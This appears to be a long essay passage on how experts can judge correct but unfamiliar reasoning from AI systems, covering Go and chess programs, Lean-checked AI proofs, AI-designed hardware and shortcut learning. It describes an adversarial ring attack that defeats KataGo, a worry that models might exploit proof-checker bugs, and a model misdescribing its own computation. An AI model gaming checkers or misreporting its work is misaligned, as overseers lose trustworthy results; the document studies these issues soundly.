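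The experts had been partly right. Lin notes that players still consider the full textbook sequence bad for the invader. That sequence ended with two exchanges in which the invader secured the corner and the opponent strengthened the wall. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that AlphaGo left these exchanges out, which made the corner slightly less safe but kept the wall weaker. Lin calls the exchanges a blind spot because everyone who had learned the sequence would play them automatically.

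The professionals had in effect estimated the first move's chance of leading to a win by imagining how they would continue. Their estimate may have been about right for anyone who continued that way. Math-Shepherd's labels can be wrong in the same way, because they depend on how a model continues a solution. A reviewer marking AlphaGo's moves one by one would have rejected the invasion before seeing where it departed from the textbook.

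Baker and Fan give a similar example involving the proverb that stones on the second line bring only defeat. In one game AlphaGo played six stones along that line for just four points of territory. Most players would have rejected this at once, but the stones kept White's groups apart and AlphaGo went on to reach a winning position. DeepMind picked these examples from its own program's successes, so they show that the old rules have exceptions but not how common those exceptions are.

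Human players also worked out why the invasion was good, since AlphaGo had only played the moves. Li Zhe argued that it deprives the 4-4 stone of its base in the corner, so the wall can become a target. Players then tested the explanation against each other.

### Professional moves before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for a wider change in more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They took the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after its own preferred move. Each move's score, in percentage points, is

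100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning with its own choice and 52% with the player's, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference. Players' scores changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then rose sharply.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made each game different from every earlier game in the data. After 2016 this move began to come earlier, although it should come later as more games are recorded. They then estimated how well these first new moves scored, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. In the table, zero is the average score for other moves played before the programs appeared.

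| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before superhuman programs, new moves were about 0.6 of a point worse than other moves, so a professional who distrusted novelty was right on average. Afterwards the gap was less than 0.1 of a point.

Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the players' improvement. Scores rose even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which time almost every game has reached a sequence with no precedent. They also rose on moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. These results don't rule out players learning to prefer the kind of move KataGo prefers, since its second choice also scores well. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that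 professionals now train with KataGo and similar programs every day.

This study uses KataGo as its reference standard. Counting wins can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because one player in each game between them still has to lose. KataGo is a reasonable standard because it can beat all of them. But if it shared a mistake with the programs that players learned from, players who adopted that mistake would appear to have improved. The timing suggests that the programs caused the change, though Shin and colleagues say only that they may have.

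### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still identify many human chess concepts in its network. The overlap may have limits. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another network, which plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. A reviewer who knew only human concepts might follow only part of what such a program computes.

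Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the part that humans lack. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. The researchers represented a concept as a vector v, a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for the simplest vector that separated the good line from the bad ones:

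minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t.

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations t moves into the preferred line and an inferior one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which is small when most of them are zero. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the inferior one. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero's plan was meant to avoid.

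Many of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers found positions that exemplified it. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. The earlier version learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

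To test for novelty, they tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from the same number of patterns in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty test compares only games, so it could count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but seldom get a chance to use it.

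Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They first solved one set without help. Next they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words. Finally they solved a new set based on the same concepts. Each grandmaster had three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each set.

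| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This draws the pawn forward and weakens Black's king. Three moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight, together worth six. The sacrifice gives White the better position, but it would lose if the pawn had not moved. By ordinary chess principles, the retreat would seem pointless and the sacrifice a blunder.

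The results are encouraging but don't establish much. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight after the lesson, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be at most nearly three times the standard error, so chance is still not an obvious explanation, but the result is much less certain than reported.

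The study also had no control group of players who solved both sets without a lesson, or who studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts. The second set may have been easier. The lesson may also have taught the grandmasters only to look for odd, quiet moves, a possibility Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that grandmasters look for such moves anyway, which is plausible but untested. They could have tested it with a lesson on unrelated AlphaZero positions, a comparison they had used when teaching the weaker version of the program.

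Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who found an equally good alternative got no credit. They call the study a proof of concept. It suggests that experts can come to recognise some unfamiliar reasoning after seeing a few examples, which is useful to know before asking them to mark it.

### Perfect play without reasoning

Near the end of a chess game, a computer can play perfectly by looking up positions instead of evaluating them. It uses an endgame tablebase, a file that lists the result of every position with a small number of pieces. Since 2018, free tablebases have covered positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, except those where castling is still possible.

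Programmers build a tablebase backwards. They start with every checkmate and label it a loss for the player to move. Any position from which a player can move into a lost position for the opponent is a win. Any position from which every move leads to a win for the opponent is a loss. The program repeats these two rules until they add nothing new, and whatever remains is a draw. The table can also store D, the number of single moves until mate:

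D(win) = 1 + the smallest D among the lost positions the player can hand over,

D(loss) = 1 + the largest D among the positions the player can reach.

These tables have also corrected expert opinion. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which they thought a lone knight could hold out against two bishops, and for over a century the standard view was that this ending is usually a draw. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table showing that the bishops nearly always win, although they may need 66 moves to capture the knight. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves, and for long stretches even a grandmaster can't see any progress.

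A reviewer who asked why a program using a chess tablebase had chosen a move would get only a number from the table, with no plan to assess, which makes a tablebase almost useless for teaching. The move is correct if it preserves the best available result, and an expert who dislikes it is wrong. The reviewer can usefully check only the program that built the table. That check requires the rules of chess and some care with code but no judgement about good play, so a tablebase is unusually easy to trust.

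### KataGo and the ring

KataGo has no such guarantee. On average, it is far stronger than any human in ordinary games, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that researchers trained specifically to beat it. The attacker builds a small group of stones inside KataGo's area and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and loses all of it.

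The attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, an amateur player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made attacks harder but did not stop them. A new version of the ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network. The developers added more positions in February 2024, and the researchers trained another attacker, which used a larger, more oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps of search per move. These results are more than two years old, and later networks may do better.

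The researchers note that humans can easily handle all the shapes in these attacks correctly. An expert who saw KataGo ignore the threat to its ring would have been right to call it a mistake, even though KataGo would beat that expert in a normal game. Someone who had concluded from move 37 that strange moves by superhuman programs are probably brilliant would have wrongly trusted KataGo.

The expert's objection is of a different kind in this case. A professional who disliked the early 3-3 invasion was weighing territory against influence, which nobody can measure exactly. Whether the ring can escape capture depends on a limited number of moves, and a player can read them out one by one. Expert judgement deserves more weight against a stronger program when it rests on something so easy to check. (How far this extends to other ways of telling a sound method from a shortcut is a larger question.)

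But reviewing KataGo's games would probably not have exposed the weakness. Large rings under attack are rare in normal play, so an expert could have read thousands of games without seeing one. Exposing the weakness took an opponent that was searching for weaknesses. It also has little effect on Shin and colleagues' scores, because a large surrounded ring seldom forms in the first 60 moves.

### What games make possible

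The undisputed result is only part of what makes games useful for testing expert judgement. A result belongs to a whole game, and one game can't show which of its moves deserved the credit. Go and chess programs get round this by replaying the same position many times. Suppose a familiar move wins 50% of the time and an unfamiliar one wins 52%. The standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5/√n after n games, so for a gap of 0.02 to be twice the standard error,

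n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 2,500.

A program can play 2,500 games from one position without harming anyone. A doctor who wants to compare two treatments that closely needs thousands of similar patients, and can't restore any of them to their original condition to try the other treatment. Even in Go, how well a move does in the replays depends on who plays the rest of the game, as the 3-3 invasion showed.

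Games also have fixed rules and a small board, so a program can search for positions in which another program fails. The researchers found the ring this way. An engineer can search for failures in a simulated bridge, but only for the loads and materials that the simulation represents correctly.

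## Proofs and designs that work but that no expert can follow

Mathematics has fixed rules too, and a computer can check that every step of a proof obeys them, so people can know that a proof is right without understanding it. This happened on 20 November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is the sum

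ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the conjecture, if true, limits as tightly as possible the gap between the number of primes below any given point and the best simple estimate of that number. The error would have at most about half as many digits as the count itself.

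Levent Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. Unlike his December announcement about the abc conjecture and other problems, this release contained complete proofs. It had 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note and no paper. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that number a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human has read all the code.

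### How a proof checker works

About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version with only one rule, which is that B may come next if A and "A implies B" both appear earlier in the list. A reader can check that a line follows by finding the two earlier lines and comparing symbols, without knowing why anyone would want B. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in this form.

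Lean uses a different system, called type theory, that is just as mechanical. Every object has a type, and a function accepts only objects of the right type, much as a spreadsheet won't multiply a number by a name. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, Lean only has to confirm that the types match.

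A small program called the kernel does this checking. Mistakes anywhere else, including in the software that helps people write proofs, cannot make a false theorem pass. The lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". The kernel checks a step the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it, and whether or not anyone has used the method before. Of the five senses of "correct", the kernel tests only validity.

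Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a shared library. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

### Four tests of a verified proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post gives four questions to ask about any theorem that someone says Lean has checked. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which went through the same four questions and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

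Buzzard began with whether the formal statement says what it should. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Alpöge did not have to write his own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained one that specialists had examined. In ordinary notation it reads:

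for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Next, the code has to compile, meaning that Lean must process all of it without errors. Size alone can make this hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, including the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, whose *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records no errors in any of the 175,187 files.

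Code that compiles may still prove something other than the intended statement. Suppose a file deep in the project replaced the zeta function with a function that equals 1 everywhere. The statement about its zeros would look the same but be trivially true, since the function would have no zeros. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the one Alpöge's code proves and found them identical.

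An author could also cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4.

The last possibility is a bug in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that this had become a worry in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding such bugs. Some people feared that a model told to prove a theorem would exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen a model do this unless someone asked it to.

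The remedy is to run several checkers written by different programmers, though their agreement means less if the checkers are likely to share a mistake. One checker of the Riemann proof, nanoda, is written in a different programming language and took 28 minutes to check it. But separate programs could still share a flaw in Lean's underlying logic. Breitner had just built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement, provided set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

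Some checkers did not accept everything at first. One stopped on five files because they exceeded its default computation limit, and it passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of the checker con-leche could not handle one construction in the proof and returned a code meaning "declined" rather than "rejected". The annotators of PRM800K had no "declined" option for steps that took too long to verify.

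### What people still had to judge

Somebody has to read the statement and decide whether it expresses what mathematicians mean. For the Riemann proof, the statement is about twenty lines long, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. The first formal version lacked the clause s ≠ 1, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to produce about −0.977 there. If that arbitrary value had been 0, the hypothesis as written would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

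A single symbol can matter as much. Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. One of these uses only the odd numbers:

1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + … = (1 − 1/2^s) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero whenever 2^s = 1. That happens at s = 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), which has real part 0. Alpöge's statement covers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1, so it excludes this one. The statement would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0.

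Misstatements of that kind are the less dangerous ones, because nobody can prove a false statement if the axioms are consistent. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, Xena calls it by far the strongest evidence available, since the necessary definitions run to about 5,600 lines and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. But a proof provides no protection against a statement that is true and too weak. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI never said it did.)

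People also choose the axioms. Results going back to 1997 show that a system like Lean's and standard set theory can largely be translated into each other, with some added assumptions about very large infinite sets. This makes Lean's axioms about as safe as the ones mathematicians already use, but it doesn't prove either system consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system rich enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) gives a different reason for confidence, which is that the current foundations have survived a century of strenuous testing. That is close to Goodman's account of how rules and inferences justify each other, except that a contradiction in the foundations would be hard to dismiss.

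Verifying a proof in Lean also doesn't verify any English explanation that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Their paper showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The same defect appeared when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1. Its computation was sound, but it described a different one. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because it has no written version.

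### Hard to find and easy to check

Some surprising results need less machinery than this. Four months earlier, Alpöge had announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable, another of Anthropic's models. Monash Lens used his message as the title of *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn each point (x, y, z) into another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near a point, and wherever it isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. With one variable, the determinant is the derivative. If that is a nonzero constant, the map is a straight line such as 3x + 2, which can be reversed everywhere. The conjecture was that, for any number of variables, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the whole map has a polynomial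 inverse.

Alpöge's counterexample is a single map in three variables. A reader can check it by differentiating three polynomials, combining the nine derivatives into a determinant and confirming that everything cancels except a constant. Two different points that the map sends to the same place are then enough to show that it has no inverse. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of computer algebra for this check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

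The Riemann proof differs partly because the hypothesis is true. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, and one nontrivial zero off the critical line would have refuted the hypothesis, but a proof had to cover infinitely many zeros at once.

A result can be easy to check and still be partly unexplained. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that some simple properties account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the counterexample, but they could not explain the coefficients. Like the equation 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the counterexample is plainly right whether or not anyone knows how to find another.

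### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians first argued about whether to accept a proof that no person could check by hand after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer go through them.

Three years later the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changed what "proof" means. He wrote that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, whose colleagues trust him so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was similar, except that engineering and physics provide evidence that computers are reliable. He concluded that the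 four-colour theorem rests partly on something like an experiment.

Claude is a lot like Simon, but nobody had to accept the Riemann hypothesis on Claude's authority. People relied on the checker, a program that is far smaller and simpler than a language model and that others can rewrite from scratch. Tymoczko's point still applies to the checker and the machine it runs on. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof too, which mostly resolves his worry about the original program.

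The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with extensive computation. After several years, a team of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify all of it. The journal published it anyway. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof so that a computer could check it, which took about 20 person-years and produced about 500,000 lines of code. The referees could follow the argument well enough but could not be sure it was right, and the formal check added that certainty.

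The German mathematician Peter Scholze once asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems because he had "some small lingering doubts". According to a 2026 presentation from the organisation behind Lean, the team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann result is not yet what mathematicians should want from a proof. They had made much the same argument about the Navier–Stokes result in *After Math* (2026).

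Their argument starts from the idea that most knowledge depends on testimony, but a proof gives reasons that do not, because anyone can in principle check it alone. They admit that in practice mathematicians constantly rely on one another's work, so the argument depends heavily on what is possible in principle. Someone could in principle read the Lean code too, though at ten seconds a line, its 17 million lines would take about 24 years of full-time work. The check that people do run involves surprisingly little testimony. Sutherland published instructions for repeating it on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Someone who follows them relies on hardware and a checker, but needn't trust Alpöge, Claude or any number theorist.

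De Toffoli and Duede add that a proof can do this job only if experts can grasp its ideas and pass them on. This was true before proof checkers existed, when somebody had to understand a proof to verify it. But that doesn't show that understanding is still necessary now that there is another way to verify a proof, and De Toffoli and Duede grant that a formalisation "secures certainty".

De Toffoli and Duede then observe that the released proof is neither intelligible nor shareable, and conclude that people have an answer to Riemann's question but not a solution. The observation was true in November, but it describes how far people have got in understanding the code. It would be odd if the same files became a proof only after someone wrote a good enough guide to them. They could reply that the guide would be the proof. The disagreement would then be largely about the word "proof", since both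 sides accept that the theorem is certain and that nobody can yet explain it.

It seems better to treat certainty and understanding as separate goods, since each can exist without the other. De Toffoli and Duede mention a celebrated theorem of the American mathematician William Thurston, whose insight reached his colleagues with incomplete proofs, which critics said made it a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". A clearer example appeared on the same day as Alpöge's release. Alessandro Masullo wrote his 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI, for other mathematicians to read, and Torres notes that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems. According to McBurnett, around ninety people and their coding agents then formalised it and found 293 statements that were false as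 printed. Experts could read Masullo's proof but not Alpöge's, yet Masullo's was the one that failed, because the whole argument rested on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Certainty is what matters when deciding whether a piece of reasoning is correct. Mathematicians want more than certainty, and De Toffoli and Duede are right to insist on that. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offered a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, gives both certitude and understanding as reasons to want a proof on its page about the problem. Hales values reliability most in mathematics, because science and civilisation depend on it. Thurston judged success by whether people could think more clearly about mathematics.

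### Generating and digesting proofs

Tao's essay explains that producing a hard proof used to require learning a lot on the way, so the number of problems solved was a fair measure of the other benefits of the work. With AI, people can get a proof without that learning, so Tao separates generating a proof from digesting it. He divides the work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept it and use it in their own work, and adding it to textbooks, often in a quite different form. Computers have sped up the first two stages far more than the last two.

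He also warns that explanations can be too smooth. In a paper by a person, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies. AI-written mathematics often covers trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. A polished account may be easier to approve but harder to learn from, which is a problem for anyone who judges reasoning by its text.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. The rule makes sense for journals, since referees have limited time, but calling the Riemann proof incomplete could mislead, because nothing is missing from the argument.

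In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of three AI-assisted results released on 20 November. The result about the Euler equations for fluids had a readable proof, and the paper on the Navier–Stokes equations had a clear strategy but needed better writing. Buzzard said of the Riemann proof, in a remark to The Register that McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

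Work to make the proof easier to follow began at once. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used three AI models to write a 265-page guide. He acknowledges on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to depend on the Lean code for those.

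Mathematicians have also started to use the proof before they understand it. Within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to a related hypothesis about families of number systems, though Axiom's result still assumes three published theorems. So people can build on a proof they don't yet understand, at least when they have AI to help them.

### Chips and gravitational-wave detectors

A design works if the finished device does what it should. Engineers have no proof-checking kernel to confirm this, so they measure the device or, before it exists, simulate it.

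In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, published a method for designing radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. Besides transistors, such chips need small metal structures that guide and combine electromagnetic waves. Engineers normally build these structures from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, whose behaviour they can estimate. The Princeton team instead used a grid in which each square could be either metal or empty. Even a 16-by-16 grid allows 2^256 patterns, about 10^77, and a proper electromagnetic simulation of one pattern is slow. So the team trained a neural network to predict a pattern's behaviour quickly, and used it to search for patterns with the properties they wanted.

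The results look like random blotches. The team had an amplifier and other circuits built with such structures and measured their performance, so the evidence goes beyond simulation. Sengupta said of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also warned that the method produces some faulty layouts that human designers have to correct.

The gap in understanding here is fairly narrow. The laws that govern metal and electromagnetic waves are well known, and a simulation can show the fields in any one pattern. But the engineers can't look at the shape and see what it will do, or say which squares they could safely change. An engineer who rejected the layout because it resembled nothing in a textbook would make a false rejection, and a measurement could show the mistake. However, while the Lean proof covers every zero of the zeta function, a test of an amplifier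 covers only the chips, frequencies and temperatures tested.

The evidence for the detector designs is weaker, because nobody has built them. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, which detectors such as LIGO in the United States find by comparing laser beams sent along perpendicular arms several kilometres long. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari started from a large network of lasers, mirrors and other adjustable parts. A program simulated the network's sensitivity, changed the settings to increase that sensitivity, and repeated this from many starting points. The team published 50 of the designs. In simulation, the best would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best existing design would. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, that means seeing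 about 3.7 times as far.

The simulation is like Lean's axioms in that the results follow from whatever physics the programmers put in. But a real detector may not behave as the program assumes. For example, extra mirrors have to stay aligned, and noise that the model omits could cancel the gain.

Adhikari, who works on LIGO, found the first designs incomprehensible, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that the researchers needed months to work out how one design worked. It had an additional ring, about three kilometres long, in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. The ring used an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. Once the researchers recognised the principle, they could explain why the ring should help and which parts of the design it needed. Such an explanation is especially useful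 for a machine that would be expensive to build and whose performance nobody can yet measure.

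## How to tell a valid unfamiliar method from a shortcut

A shortcut is a method that succeeds on the usual test cases by relying on something that fails when conditions change. A model's shortcut can look just like a sound method that nobody recognises, because both give right answers in a way that no expert would. Engineers face the same doubt about a design that none of them can follow, which may work for a good reason or may depend on something peculiar to the tests it passed.

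Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures by at least three features: shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Their network used location, and when they moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing.

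In this account, a shortcut both fails on data that differ systematically from the training data and departs from the "intended solution", which here is to go by shape. But Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. The experimenters had wanted to study eyesight, but smell worked very well for getting through the maze.

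It is better to leave the intended solution out of the definition and ask only where the method works. If the pictures come from a printed form that always has stars in the same two corners, then going by location is reliable. If the shapes can appear anywhere, it is a shortcut. People's intentions still matter, because someone has to say where the model will be used. But a hospital can say which patients and scanners a model must handle without saying how the model should reach a diagnosis. (The range will always be a little vague, since nobody can list every condition that might change.)

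### Patterns that people cannot see

Someone can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier will label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many took them as a sign that networks rely on noise.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different explanation. Let f be a feature, meaning a number computed from an image x, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

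E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature can meet the first condition and fail the second. To find out whether networks use such features, the researchers altered ordinary photographs slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

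The new network got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would get 10%, and normal training got 95.3%. In a harder version, all the pictures in a class got the same wrong label, so anything visible in them would have taught the network to give wrong answers, but it still got 43.7% right. The invisible changes must therefore have carried information about what real cats look like to a network.

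Whether relying on these features is a shortcut depends on the range of images the program must handle. The features work on new photographs of the usual kind but fail when someone tampers with the image. That may be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday pictures but not in one that reads road signs.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, warns against assuming that a predictive feature must be real. He adds a third category to signal and noise, the artefact, which is a product of the instrument that can still carry information. You can work out where the light was from a lens flare, even though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes how flickering light in a forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a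 feature of the forest.

Buckner is equally wary of dismissing a feature because people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. He suggests looking for the same feature with several methods, as sociologists do when they don't fully trust any one survey. He also suggests checking whether acting on the feature changes anything else.

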